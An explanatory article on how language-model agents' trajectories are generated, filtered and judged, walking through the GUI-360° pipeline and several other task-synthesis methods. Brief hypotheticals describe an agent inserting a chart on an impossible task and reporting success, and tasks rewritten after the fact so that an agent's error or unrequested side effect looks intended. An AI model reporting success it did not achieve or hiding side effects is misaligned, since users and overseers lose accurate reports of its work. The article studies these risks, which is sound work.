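# Collecting agent trajectories automatically, and the risks of letting a language model judge the data

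## What agent trajectories are and why models collect and sort them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate, such as a Word document, a website, a code repository or a set of tools. This software is the agent's environment. An agent can click, type, run commands or query a database, then look at the result and choose its next action, while a chatbot only returns text. Developers train and test agents on trajectories. A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt at one task: the instruction, what the agent observed, the reasoning text it wrote, the actions it took and the state in which it left the environment.

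People can make trajectories by doing tasks while a program logs every click, but language models now make most of them. The models find or write the tasks, attempt thousands of them, and increasingly decide which attempts are good enough to keep.

Here is a short invented run. The instruction is to add up the March travel expenses in expenses.xlsx and put the total in cell B1 of its Summary sheet.

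| Step | Reasoning text | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The workbook has to be open first. | Open expenses.xlsx | Two sheets, Expenses and Summary. Expenses lists 40 payments by date, category and amount. |
| 2 | Only travel payments from March count. | Filter Expenses for "Travel" and "March" | Three rows stay visible: 120, 85 and 240. |
| 3 | 120 + 85 + 240 = 445. | Type 445 into B1 of Summary | B1 shows 445. |
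| 4 | Closing without saving would lose the change. | Save the file | The title bar shows no unsaved changes. |
| 5 | Nothing remains to do. | Finish, reporting a total of 445 | The run ends. |

The layout follows *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it keeps the plan and intermediate results available for later steps. Real runs are usually much longer than five steps. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from human recordings of desktop work, and its median item has 121 steps.

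In the invented run, B1 holds the total and the file is saved, but the agent left the filter on, so the next person to open the Expenses sheet will see three rows out of forty. The instruction neither asked for the filter to stay on nor ruled it out, so a person or a program has to decide whether the run counts as a success.

### Learning from accepted runs

The teacher is the model whose runs developers collect, and the student is the model they train on those runs. Usually the teacher is the stronger of the two, though a model can also learn from its own runs. The basic method is supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation. The student receives a run up to some point and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the student so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. Over a whole dataset, it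 minimises

L(θ) = − Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ log p(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ ; θ)

Here θ stands for the student's adjustable parameters, aᵢₜ is the t-th token that the teacher wrote in run i, and hᵢₜ is everything that came before it in that run. The weight wᵢ is 1 if the developers kept the run and 0 if they threw it away. A token to which the student already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, while one to which it gives 0.05 adds about 3 and has a much larger effect on the parameters. The inner sum covers only the teacher's reasoning and actions, so the student has to learn what to do when it sees three filtered rows, but not how to predict the spreadsheet. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also computed the loss only on the model's own output.

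The formula doesn't measure whether the run was right, so that information can enter only through wᵢ. If the teacher misread a column and the run stayed in the dataset, the student learns that mistake as strongly as it learns everything else.

The usual way to set the weights is rejection sampling. Developers run the teacher on many tasks, often several times each, check every run, and fine-tune on those that pass. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version for chatbots in which a reward model, trained to score answers, ranks the candidates and the developers keep the best. For agents, the check is more often pass or fail. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call the method standard for training agents but point out that it is wasteful, discarding roughly 61% of SWE-smith, a set of about 25,000 runs on programming tasks.

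Rejection sampling also tilts the data towards tasks the teacher solves easily. If the teacher solves one task nine times in ten and another once in ten, ten attempts at each will leave, on average, nine runs of the easy task and one of the hard one. To counter this, developers can keep a single run per task or vary the number of attempts between tasks. *EvoCUA* (2026), a pipeline for computer-use agents, adapts the number of attempts to how well the agent already does on each task.

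A verifier is any procedure that decides whether a run succeeded. It can be a program, a language model or both together. A language model that serves as a verifier, or as part of one, is called a judge. The filter is the rule for keeping or discarding a run based on the verifier's verdict, and the same verifier can be used with a strict filter or a lax one. Zeng and colleagues required a perfect score on five of their six kinds of task, but accepted two thirds on the sixth, a hard set of web tasks, because requiring a perfect score there would have left too few runs.

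Verifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failed run that the verifier accepts. Suppose the agent misses a fourth March trip in the workbook because someone filed it under "Train" instead of "Travel". A judge that sees only the last screenshot finds a plausible number in B1 and accepts the run. A false negative is a successful run that the verifier rejects, as when a checking program requires a formula in B1 and the agent typed the correct number by hand. Lù and colleagues name both as dangers of filtering with a judge. A false negative wastes a good run, and if these errors cluster on one kind of task, the dataset ends up with fewer examples of it. A false positive leaves a failed run in the dataset, and a model trained on that data learns to imitate it.

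### Why people do not supply the runs

The internet holds an enormous amount of text but very few click-by-click records of people doing tasks on a computer. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, start from this shortage and judge human demonstrations too expensive and slow to fill it. According to *Fara-7B* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the same family, one task can take dozens of steps, and most of them may need a human to annotate and explain them.

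*OpenCUA* (2025) reports the cost of having people record trajectories. Its part-time annotators were students, staff of annotation companies and workers from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. They recorded 22,000 tasks in six months, at roughly ten tasks an hour, for about 20,000 dollars. Recorded clicks come without reasoning text, so the developers paid about 60 cents more per task for a model to write it, which brought the total to about 32,000 dollars.

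That works out at about 90 cents of human labour per task, less than the complaints might suggest. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports costs of 60 cents for each of its own machine-made runs and 27 to 55 cents for those of three similar pipelines, while Awadallah and colleagues report about a dollar per task for their previous pipeline. For short tasks, then, price alone hardly explains the move to machines, and time explains more of it. At ten tasks an hour, people would need 150,000 hours to produce 1.5 million runs, the size of the largest set below. The gap is wider still for long tasks, and even checking them is slow. Reviewers in *AgentHorizon* needed 212.5 hours to check 850 items, or 15 minutes each.

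Human demonstrations also need filtering, because people sometimes fail the task. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked at human demonstrations for a sample of 120 tasks from a large Android dataset and found that about 36% had failed. People had stopped early, done the wrong task or got a detail of it wrong.

An automated pipeline has five stages. Developers find tasks, or have a model write them. They prepare environments where an agent can carry out the tasks. They run the teacher on every task, filter the runs, and use the remaining ones to train a student or test other agents. In *GUI-360°*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated most of this sequence for Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

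### From written instructions to judged runs

Methods for collecting this data automatically developed over about four years. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated the process until the gains levelled off. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer, had it produce reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning as though the model had never seen the answer. Nobody checked the reasoning itself. The method assumes that reasoning is better if it reaches the right answer. That is reasonable on average, but one of the test sets was multiple choice with five options, so a blind guess would pass one time in five. Yao and colleagues soon applied the idea to agents, fine-tuning smaller models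 on 3,000 runs that had ended in correct answers. At the end of the same year, in *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a model write the tasks as well. They started from 175 handwritten tasks, showed GPT-3 eight examples at a time and collected some 52,000 new instructions with answers. They used simple rules to remove near-duplicates and malformed items, but none of these rules tested whether an answer was correct. When one of the researchers reviewed 200 samples, only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Training on the set still improved GPT-3 a great deal.

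In 2023 several groups combined tasks written by models with runs produced by models. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, gathered 16,464 real APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), had ChatGPT write instructions that needed them, and then had it search for a chain of calls that fulfilled each instruction. The search, which could abandon a dead end and try another branch, yielded 126,486 pairs of instruction and solution. Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, trained a small open model on 500 successful GPT-4 runs on a question-answering task, which raised its share of exactly correct answers from 14.8% to 26.2%. Zeng and colleagues began with 35,341 instructions across six kinds of task and kept 1,866 runs, about one in nineteen. *AgentBank* (2024) collected more than 50,000 runs.

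Many of these early filters relied on something outside the model, such as a reference answer or a benchmark's own scoring program. Most everyday software has neither, so Pan and colleagues used models to judge agents on websites and phones. In one design, GPT-4V, a model that reads images, judged the screen directly. In another, one model described the screen in words and a second reasoned over the description. On iPhone tasks, for which no benchmark existed, they collected 737 runs from an agent, kept only the steps that a judge had marked as progress, and fine-tuned the agent on those. The agent completed 8 of 52 test tasks before this training and 14 after it, compared with 11 after training on all the data unfiltered. The three-task difference between filtered and unfiltered training is small, but a larger experiment on Android pointed in the same direction.

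The pipelines of 2025 and 2026 use the same method on a far larger scale. *Toucan* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) produced 1.5 million runs with tools from 495 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. In *Fara-1.5*, an agent built on GPT-5.4 attempts tasks on live websites and on six imitation sites built for the purpose. A run enters the training set only if it passes separate checks for correctness, efficiency and whether the agent asked the user before irreversible steps when it should have. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) drew programming tasks from 100,000 changes to public code repositories, and its teacher model, Kimi K3, often needed hours to solve a single task.

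### When one model writes, does and grades

As models took over more stages of the process, the same model began to handle several of them. Qin and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the instructions and find the solutions, and their evaluator, which scored the resulting student model, also ran on ChatGPT. In *Toucan*, five models wrote tasks, including GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2. Kimi-K2 rated the quality of the tasks, both models and a third carried them out, and GPT-OSS judged how completely and concisely each run did its task. When GPT-OSS attempted a task it had written, the same model family wrote the task, carried it out and judged the result.

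Using a program to check answers does not by itself make the check independent of the model. For their operating-system tasks, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 write the task, a reference solution and the script that compares answers, and then had another instance of GPT-4 attempt the task. A match shows that the two instances agree. The check was selective, since only 195 of 647 tasks yielded a run worth keeping, but it could not catch a misunderstanding that both instances shared.

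In the expenses workbook, a model that writes the task may overlook the trip filed under "Train" and record 445 as the correct answer. A teacher of the same kind filters for "Travel" and also gets 445. The judge makes the same mistake and approves the answer, because the screen shows three travel payments that add up to 445.

Developers have decent reasons for working this way. A strong model may be the only practical checker at this scale, and spotting a wrong answer is often easier than producing the right one. Xu and colleagues chose Kimi-K2 to rate tasks after comparing candidates on cost and agreement with human ratings, and they split the writing among five models to dilute the bias of any one. Some pipelines also have a more reliable check. In *Marathoner*, the tests come with code that human developers wrote, and Zhang and colleagues keep a run only if every test passes, so a persuasive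 explanation from the teacher cannot get a failed run accepted.

A judge is more likely to catch the teacher's mistakes if it has evidence the teacher lacked, such as the contents of the saved file or an answer that someone established independently beforehand. If the judge relies on the same screenshots and tends to read them the same way, it can make the same mistake and accept the run, and the student then trains on that run with a weight of 1.

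## One pipeline from start to finish: GUI-360°

GUI-360° is a dataset of agent runs in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which researchers from Microsoft and several universities published in November 2025. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did the tasks. Both models are old, and a current agent would probably finish many more. The pipeline is still a good example because Mu and colleagues documented every stage, from the first search query to the final verdict, and published the failed runs along with the successful ones.

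### From a search query to a concrete task

Mu and colleagues wanted tasks that people really have, so they collected 78,153 questions about the three applications. They took 749 from help pages inside the applications, 7,008 from forums and other websites, and 70,396 from search engines, so nine in ten are search queries that someone typed. People mostly search for what they don't know how to do. Routine chores that someone knows how to do but would like to hand over, such as adding up the March travel expenses, are probably rarer in such a collection than in office life.

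One example query in the paper is "How to make text bold?" An agent can't act on this until it has a document and knows which text to change. Preparing a separate document for each of the 78,000 queries would be a lot of work and mostly redundant, since many need only a page with some text on it. So a GPT model read each query and extracted its requirements, such as a table or an image. The pipeline grouped queries with similar requirements and wrote a short description of a suitable starting document for each group. People then built the documents that the most queries needed: 30 for Word, 30 for Excel and 6 for PowerPoint. A prepared starting state that many tasks can share is called an environment template. Mu and colleagues say these 66 templates cover about 95% of the queries, but they don't explain how they got that figure.

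The templates can be very plain. *Large Action Models* (2024), by an overlapping Microsoft team, shows three templates from an earlier pipeline for Word, with descriptions such as "A doc with a chart."

The next stage is task instantiation, which turns a vague request into a concrete instruction for a particular environment. A language model receives the query together with descriptions and screenshots of the available templates and picks the one that fits best. If none fits, the pipeline drops the query. (Microsoft's documentation page *Instantiation*, which covers related code, describes a riskier rule in which the program picks a template at random when matching fails.) The model then rewrites the query to suit the chosen document, so "How to make text bold?" becomes "make the text 'Hello World' bold in the current document".

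The rewriting changes the task as well as the wording. The person who typed the query asked a question and may have wanted an explanation, but the agent receives an instruction to carry out. That person may also have been struggling with every heading in a long thesis, while the agent only has to find two words. Real users therefore determine the topics of the tasks in GUI-360°, but the model and the templates largely determine their difficulty.

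### Rejecting tasks before running them

A language model then checked every candidate task and either kept it or rejected it for one of five reasons. The percentages below are out of all candidate tasks for each application.

| Verdict | Example | Word | Excel | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected: needs another application | Printing, or merging files across applications | 15.61% | 13.27% | 12.13% |
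| Rejected: needs content the template lacks | Changing a chart in a file that has none | 2.93% | 4.18% | 7.51% |
| Rejected: no concrete action | "Edit text", without saying which text | 1.56% | 1.68% | 3.65% |
| Rejected: concerns the application's version | Updating or downgrading Word | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Rejected: irrelevant or otherwise invalid | A task unrelated to the application | 2.70% | 6.98% | 1.46% |
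| Kept | Making "Hello World" bold | 77.02% | 73.76% | 74.97% |

In total, the filter kept 59,553 of 79,075 tasks, or 75.3%.

About half of the rejected tasks in Excel and PowerPoint, and two thirds of those in Word, were rejected because they need another application. Excluding these tasks makes sense when each environment is a single prepared file, but it also removes a kind of work that makes desktop agents useful. The filter would reject the example Mu and colleagues use to explain why desktop tasks are hard, in which the agent finds a table in a document, transforms cells in Excel and copies the results into PowerPoint.

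PowerPoint lost the largest share of tasks to missing content. It had only six templates, so a query about an embedded video, for example, had fewer files that could match it.

Mu and colleagues report a human check of finished runs but not of this filter, so the filter's error rate is unknown. If the filter wrongly rejects a task, the dataset is one task smaller. If it keeps an impossible task, the agent fails, and the run goes into the collection of failures, where it looks like the agent's mistake.

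### Running the tasks

TrajAgent, the program that carries out the tasks, contains a planner, which splits a task into subtasks, and workers, which do them. Before each action, a worker takes a screenshot and gets a list from Windows of the buttons, fields and other controls on the screen, with the name, type and exact position of each. Windows provides this information for accessibility tools such as screen readers. TrajAgent draws the controls as labelled marks on the screenshot, so the worker can choose a label instead of estimating where to click. This helps a great deal in Excel, where the average screenshot in the training data contains 416 controls, compared with 78 in Word.

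The worker then follows the ReAct loop. It can click, type, drag and scroll, and it can call functions made for each application, which select an exact phrase in Word, set the value of a cell in Excel or change the background of a slide. In the accepted runs, 81% of the actions use the mouse or keyboard and 19% call one of these functions. To make "Hello World" bold, a worker could select the phrase with a function call and then click the Bold button. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which later reused part of GUI-360°, shows a very similar pair of actions, in which the first selects the phrase "artificial intelligence (AI)" and the second clicks the yellow highlighter and marks the task as finished.

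The pipeline in *Large Action Models* instead had GPT-4 write the concrete task and the entire sequence of actions in a single call. A program then carried out the sequence with no model monitoring it. If a control in the plan didn't match anything on the screen, the pipeline discarded the task. This method needs few model calls, but it excludes tasks in which a later action depends on the result of an earlier one. TrajAgent's workers choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so they can handle an unexpected dialog box.

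A recorder saves the state of the screen before and after every action. Each step in the dataset includes several versions of the screenshot, the full tree of controls, the worker's observation and thought, and the action itself. When a task ends, TrajAgent closes or resets the environment and prepares the next one. Fifteen virtual machines ran tasks in parallel.

GPT-4o attempted the tasks first and completed 11.63% of them. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, then attempted those that GPT-4o had failed and completed 16.38% of these. GPT-4o had left 88.37% of the tasks unfinished, so the combined success rate is

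0.1163 + 0.8837 × 0.1638 ≈ 0.261

which agrees with the published 26.09%. The two models' rates don't show how much better GPT-4.1 is, because it attempted only the tasks that had already defeated GPT-4o. Word was the easiest application, with 30.50% of tasks completed after both rounds, followed by Excel with 25.78% and PowerPoint with 21.71%.

Mu and colleagues ran both models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. A second attempt by GPT-4o would probably have gone much like the first, so switching models gave each failed task a better chance of success. The procedure also avoids the excess of easy tasks that ordinary rejection sampling produces, because it drops each task after one accepted run. But hard tasks are still missing. Nearly three quarters of the tasks have no successful run, so a student model trained only on successes gets no examples of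 them.

### Judging the runs

EvaAgent, a judge built on GPT-4.1, decides which runs count as successful. It first breaks the request into separate criteria, then goes through the run step by step, with access to the screenshots, the list of controls, the actions, the worker's thoughts and the final state of the application. It accepts the run only if every criterion is met. For example, if the request is to make a heading bold and centre it, a run that only makes it bold fails.

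This rule is strict, but the judge writes the criteria itself. If its only criterion for the "Hello World" task is that the phrase is bold, a run that also deletes the next paragraph can pass.

EvaAgent follows the approach of *Large Action Models*, which used GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o could answer yes, no or unsure, and only a yes counted as success. It received screenshots and a record of what had changed in the XML, the markup in which Word stores a document. The XML records formatting explicitly, so the judge didn't have to tell from an image whether two words were bold. Mu and colleagues include the final application state in EvaAgent's evidence but don't specify whether that means the XML.

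To test the judge, Mu and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 100 randomly chosen runs, and the two agreed on 86%. The remaining 14% combines false positives and false negatives, so it doesn't by itself give the share of wrong runs among those that EvaAgent accepted. Mu and colleagues consider the judge accurate enough and prefer it to hand-written checking scripts, which they call brittle. That preference is partly justified, since each of the almost 60,000 different tasks would need its own script. For simple formatting, however, a program could have read the answer from the file, and even a few thousand such checks would have tested the judge on far more than 100 runs.

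GPT-4.1 also judged its own runs. In the calculation above, its round contributed 14.5 of the 26.1 percentage points. If the published runs have the same proportions, GPT-4.1 both performed and approved about 55% of the accepted runs. Mu and colleagues don't break down the 86% by model, so readers can't tell whether EvaAgent was more lenient towards GPT-4.1's runs than towards GPT-4o's.

The order of the rounds may have made false positives more harmful. If EvaAgent also decided which of GPT-4o's runs had failed, then wrongly accepting a run both put a bad run into the dataset and kept GPT-4.1 from attempting the task and possibly producing a good one.

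After judging, the pipeline removes any step that lacks an action, a screenshot or essential metadata. It keeps the rest of the run, so an accepted run can have a gap in the middle. When Guan and colleagues reused the data to train a model that predicts the next screen, they took only successful runs with continuous sequences and complete annotations. From these, they discarded steps in which the screen hadn't changed, the action was invalid or the data was too noisy. An unchanged screen isn't necessarily a fault, because some valid actions, such as reading a table into text, don't change the screen. Invalid actions are more of a concern, because a run can contain some and still reach the requested result. Guan and colleagues don't report how many invalid actions they found.

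### Reading the counts

The table lists the published counts in the order of the pipeline. The totals for accepted runs and all runs are sums of the published figures.

| | Number | Steps | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected queries | 78,153 | | |
| Candidate tasks | 79,075 | | |
| Tasks kept by the filter | 59,553 | | |
| Accepted runs, training split | 13,750 | 105,368 | 7.7 |
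| Accepted runs, test split | 3,439 | 26,284 | 7.6 |
| All accepted runs | 17,189 | 131,652 | 7.7 |
| Failed runs | 62,170 | 1,093,525 | 17.6 |
| All runs | 79,359 | 1,225,177 | 15.4 |

Mu and colleagues advertise more than 1.2 million steps, about 89% of which come from failed runs. They are open about including failures, but the training split has only 105,368 steps from successful runs that a developer could use as examples to imitate, less than a tenth of the advertised total.

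Mu and colleagues suggest using the failed runs for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties, and point to *Large Action Models* as an example. *Large Action Models* trained its reward model by scoring every step of a successful run +1 and every step of a failed run −1. If an agent selects the right phrase but then clicks Italic instead of Bold, both steps score −1, although selecting the phrase was correct. Under this rule, a false negative not only wastes a good run but also marks every step in it as bad.

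Failed runs are also, on average, more than twice as long as accepted ones. One possible reason is that longer tasks offer more opportunities to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would complete about 70% of seven-step tasks but only 40% of eighteen-step tasks, so even a perfect judge would leave a dataset made up mostly of short tasks. The other possibility is that the tasks were equally long, but agents that got lost kept clicking until they reached a limit. The average lengths can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing both models on the same task could. If GPT-4o failed after eighteen steps on a task that GPT-4.1 completed in seven, the extra length came from the failure and not from the task. In either case, the accepted runs give a student model few examples of long work to train on.

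The mix of applications also shifted between the collected queries and the accepted runs. Word rose from 36% to 41%, while Excel fell from 37% to 32%. PowerPoint stayed close to 27%, which is odd because it had the lowest success rate.

Several of the published numbers are inconsistent. More tasks entered the filter than there were queries, although the pipeline had already dropped queries that matched no template. Mu and colleagues mention adding synthetic variants of queries, but not how many. If 26.09% of the 59,553 remaining tasks succeeded, there should be about 15,500 accepted runs, but the dataset has 17,189. At the published success rates, the two rounds together should also have produced about 96,600 failed runs, including about 44,000 on tasks that both models failed, but the dataset contains 62,170 failed runs.

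These differences affect any estimate of the judge's errors, because the number of bad runs the judge accepts depends on how many bad runs there were. About 14% of all attempts passed according to the success rates, and about 22% according to the published runs.

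## Finding tasks and making them executable

An agent can carry out a task only if the instruction is concrete, everything it mentions exists in the environment, and the available actions are enough to finish the task. Mu and colleagues started with search queries and then looked for matching documents. Other pipelines start from the software, an agent's actions or old text, and each starting point tends to cause different problems.

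### Starting from real requests

Real requests show what people want from software, but they are short and leave out whatever the person could see on the screen. In GUI-360°, a model had to fill in those details.

Users often add to their request during a conversation with an agent. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers tasks from public records of agents working at a command line. When a record has several user messages, the first substantive one sets the topic. A model merges in later messages that clarify, restrict or extend the same task and ignores changes of subject. The model can use the agent's actions to interpret the messages, but the finished task may include only requirements that the user stated. For example, if a user asks for a script that totals expenses and later adds that refunds count as negative, the task includes both requirements.

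Such records exist only for work that people already give to agents. Python is the main language in 84.7% of the workspaces that Wu and colleagues recovered from terminal runs, and data processing, security and DevOps (deploying and operating software) make up more than 80% of the subject matter.

### Having a model propose tasks

When developers lack suitable requests, a model can invent tasks from a description of a website or a set of tools. This costs little and lets developers choose how many tasks of each kind they want. For live websites, Awadallah and colleagues first explore each site and store a summary of its content and features. For each new task, they draw values for five properties and give them to a model together with the summary.

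| Property | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Hundreds | Travel, government and health sites, with popular sites drawn more often |
| Complexity | 6 | From 1–5 steps up to 50–100 or more |
| Phrasing | 6 | Formal, casual, ambiguous, or a fragment typed on a phone |
| Interaction | 7 | Working alone, asking for a preference, asking for confirmation |
| Feasibility | 2 | Solvable or impossible |

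The model chooses an intent and a persona that suit the site, since some would make no sense there. There are 15 intents, such as comparing products, and 8 personas, such as a student on a budget. When asked for a simple, phone-style question about preferences on a property site, the model wrote "new listings near miami beach with pool maybe condo or house".

Even on a single site, the other four properties allow 6 × 6 × 7 × 2 = 504 combinations. A coverage tracker monitors how often each value comes up, so developers can see when, for example, there are too few very long tasks. But the complexity label only records the complexity the developers requested. A task labelled "50 to 100 steps" may take ten, and developers can't tell until an agent tries it.

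The tasks then go through two filters. First, simple rules remove obvious failures, such as model refusals or instructions containing a bare web address. A judge then rates each remaining task good or bad, depending on whether it describes something real with a clear goal. The judge can keep ambiguous tasks if it finds them realistic, since real users' requests are often ambiguous.

The mix includes impossible tasks on purpose, because an agent trained only on tasks it can finish sees no examples of when to stop. For *Toucan*, the collection of runs with real tool servers, Xu and colleagues created requests that none of the available tools could fulfil. For these requests, they kept only runs in which the agent called no tool. They then tested a 14-billion-parameter student model on similar requests. Before training, it correctly refrained from calling a tool 68% of the time. Training on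 ordinary tasks alone lowered this to 47%, and adding the impossible ones raised it to 78%. A task that is impossible by accident doesn't teach the agent when to stop, because the pipeline counts it as solvable.

To make the ordinary tasks, Xu and colleagues began with about 2,800 tool servers. They kept the 871 they could reach remotely and use without credentials, then tested the tools on sample questions, which left 495. Models wrote tasks for a single server, for a combination of servers, or for servers they chose themselves from 25 hand-picked ones. The models were instructed to write a realistic request that needs particular tools but doesn't name them. Their prompts included descriptions of the tools, but not the files or records the agent would find when using them.

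Kimi-K2 then scored every task from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, none of which measures whether the agent can do the task. The dimensions are how hard it is to choose the right tools, whether other tools would work equally well, the quality of the question, its realism, how easily someone could check the answer, and how stable the answer is across times and places.

In one published example, the user asks the agent to outline "my company's policy document", change "Q3 2024" to "Q1 2025" throughout and add footnotes to three sections. The task scored 5 for realism and 4.0 on average. The run used only one of the three required tools and scored 2 for completeness. The published record leaves out the judge's reasons, but the instruction neither names nor includes a file, so there may have been no document to edit.

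The same can happen with the expenses workbook from the invented run. Suppose someone asks for help making the travel expenses easier to follow. A model told only that the file is an expenses workbook might write the task "Change the pie chart on the Summary sheet to a bar chart" when the sheet has no chart, or "Email a monthly breakdown to the finance team", which an agent confined to Excel can't do. GUI-360° has a rejection category for each of these faults. If the chart task gets through, an agent might insert a pie chart, convert it to a bar chart and report success, and a judge that sees only the final screen could accept the run.

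Tasks refer to missing objects much less often if the model can explore the website before writing them. Awadallah and colleagues let the task-writing model query the database and browse the pages of their six imitation websites, so it can refer to an email that is actually in the inbox.

### Acting first and describing afterwards

In some pipelines, an agent acts first, and a model then writes an instruction that fits what it did. The actions are known to be possible because the agent has already taken them.

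OS-Genesis, a pipeline from 2025, lets an agent explore software without a task, then infers tasks from the result. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *ANCHOR* that free exploration tends to produce either very short runs or long stretches of wandering. They report that OS-Genesis runs average 5.6 steps. Their pipeline starts from 168 successful runs that people had checked for wasted steps and harmful side effects. These runs come from two desktop benchmarks, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena.

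In each of these runs, GPT-5.1 marks three to five branch points, where a new window has opened or new content has appeared, and proposes different tasks that could continue from there. For example, once the LibreOffice options dialog is open, dozens of settings are only a few clicks away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then attempts the new tasks. This produced 1,777 accepted runs averaging 17 steps, about ten for each original run.

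A model may rewrite the task during an attempt. For example, if the instruction asks for font size 20 and the agent clicks 19, the model can change the instruction to 19. It can also rewrite an instruction that mentions a file that doesn't exist. Afterwards, Qwen3-VL-32B writes a new description of the whole run and judges whether the final state satisfies it. This check is weak because a description based on the run will usually match the run's final state.

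In the expenses workbook, a model might look at the open sheet and propose "Sort the March travel payments by date". The agent sorts them by amount instead. The model rewrites the task as "Sort the March travel payments by amount", and the verifier accepts the run.

This is a valid example of the new task, and a student can learn from it. But the record no longer shows the agent's mistake, and the agent's reasoning text may still mention sorting by date. Wei and colleagues remove steps that don't make sense for the task, but they judge those steps against the rewritten task. Side effects are a bigger problem. If the agent leaves the filter on, the description may become "Show only the March travel payments, sorted by amount", which makes an oversight look like part of the user's request. Over thousands of runs, the tasks can drift towards whatever the agent tends to do.

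Wei and colleagues also compared their method with simply showing GPT-5.1 an application's opening screen and having it write a task. They trained three student models on 1,000 runs from each method and tested them on OSWorld.

| Student | Untrained | Tasks from an opening screen | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.47% | 5.14% | 7.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.93% | 5.61% | 7.94% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.82% | 17.75% | 20.56% |

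These percentages fit a test set of 214 tasks, so ANCHOR's lead, though consistent, is only four to six tasks per student. ANCHOR may also have had an advantage because its original runs came from the same benchmark. Wei and colleagues excluded those tasks from the test, but a training task could still be almost identical to a test task. For example, one task they use to compare the trained models is turning on auto-save every three minutes. That setting is in the LibreOffice options dialog, which they name as a deliberate branching point.

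For agents that call tools, developers can plan the actions instead of leaving them to exploration. Ouajdi, Giannuzzo and colleagues (2026) note in *Execution-first synthetic tool-use trace generation for LLM agents* that a request written before the actions can sound plausible but match no valid sequence of tools, need incompatible parameters or refer to missing data. They start with a workflow template, choose tools whose inputs and outputs fit together, and run the sequence. They generate the user's request, the reasoning and a reference answer only after the sequence has run successfully. The request then describes a planned sequence rather than an agent's mistake, though it may still be one that nobody would need.

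### Recovering tasks from text and old runs

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, sampled about 250,000 passages from a web corpus and found that around 14% described a procedure with several steps. In their GEM pipeline, a model extracts the procedure and invents tools for it. GLM-4.6 then writes the whole conversation in one go, including the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the tools' replies.

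In one passage, someone explains how they add text to photos before printing them, in font sizes from 8 to 96. In the run based on this passage, the agent asks where the photo is, refuses to use size 150 and tries another printer after an error. The photo, editor and printers are all fictional. Rules reject about 30% of the runs for faults such as malformed tool calls, and a judge rejects about 10% for made-up values. The judge can confirm that a file path appeared earlier in the conversation, but not that a real tool would have given the reply the model wrote.

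Training on 10,000 runs from GEM, whose tool replies are invented, raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on a benchmark of tool use in long conversations from 28.4% to 44.9%. Training on 50,000 runs from *Toucan*, which used real tools, raised it to only 35.0%. But GEM's runs average 46 messages and *Toucan*'s about 6, so GEM's advantage may come from its longer runs. Invented replies can teach a student model to ask for missing information and follow rules, but they are poor evidence of how real software behaves.

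Old agent runs are another source of tasks. Wu and colleagues reconstruct the files as they were before the agent changed them, recover the task and have a stronger teacher attempt it again. Their student scored 47.0% on a terminal benchmark before training, 36.7% after training on about 36,000 old runs and 52.1% after training on about the same number of new ones. The new teacher was stronger and more consistent in style, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, runs that make a student worse can contain tasks worth keeping.

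### Filters that read a task and filters that run it

A judge that only reads a task has to guess whether an agent can do it. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of judge as a strict filter. It keeps a task only if the judge marks it as solvable and scores it above 3 out of 5 on each of quality, realism, verifiability and stability.

The policy-document task from *Toucan* scored 4, 5, 4 and 5 on these four dimensions, so it would easily pass the threshold, and only the judge's assessment of solvability could exclude it. Xia and colleagues don't rely on such an assessment alone. Their benchmark, *Tool-Genesis*, has only 2,150 tasks, so three reviewers could spend two weeks checking, among other things, that the listed tools are enough for each task.

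A judge can also inspect the environment without attempting the task. In *Terminal-Universe*, a judge looks through the files in each workspace and decides whether they give an agent enough to work with. This can reveal a missing file, but the judge still has to guess whether the task will work.

*AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) runs each task before writing the request for it. Models build simulated services with databases, and the pipeline lists valid sequences of tool calls. A planner fills in each sequence with records from a database, such as a particular customer and order. A program runs the sequence in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and discards it if anything fails. A model then writes a request for each sequence that succeeds, in the voice of a persona.

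Applied to the expenses workbook, the two kinds of filter would catch different faults.

| Task | Reading it | Running it |
|---|---|---|
| Email a monthly breakdown to the finance team | Reveals the fault if the judge knows that the agent is confined to Excel | Fails, because the agent has no email program |
| Change the pie chart on the Summary sheet to a bar chart | Sounds fine | Fails, because there is no chart |
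| Show only the March travel payments, sorted by amount | Sounds fine | Works, although the user never asked for it |

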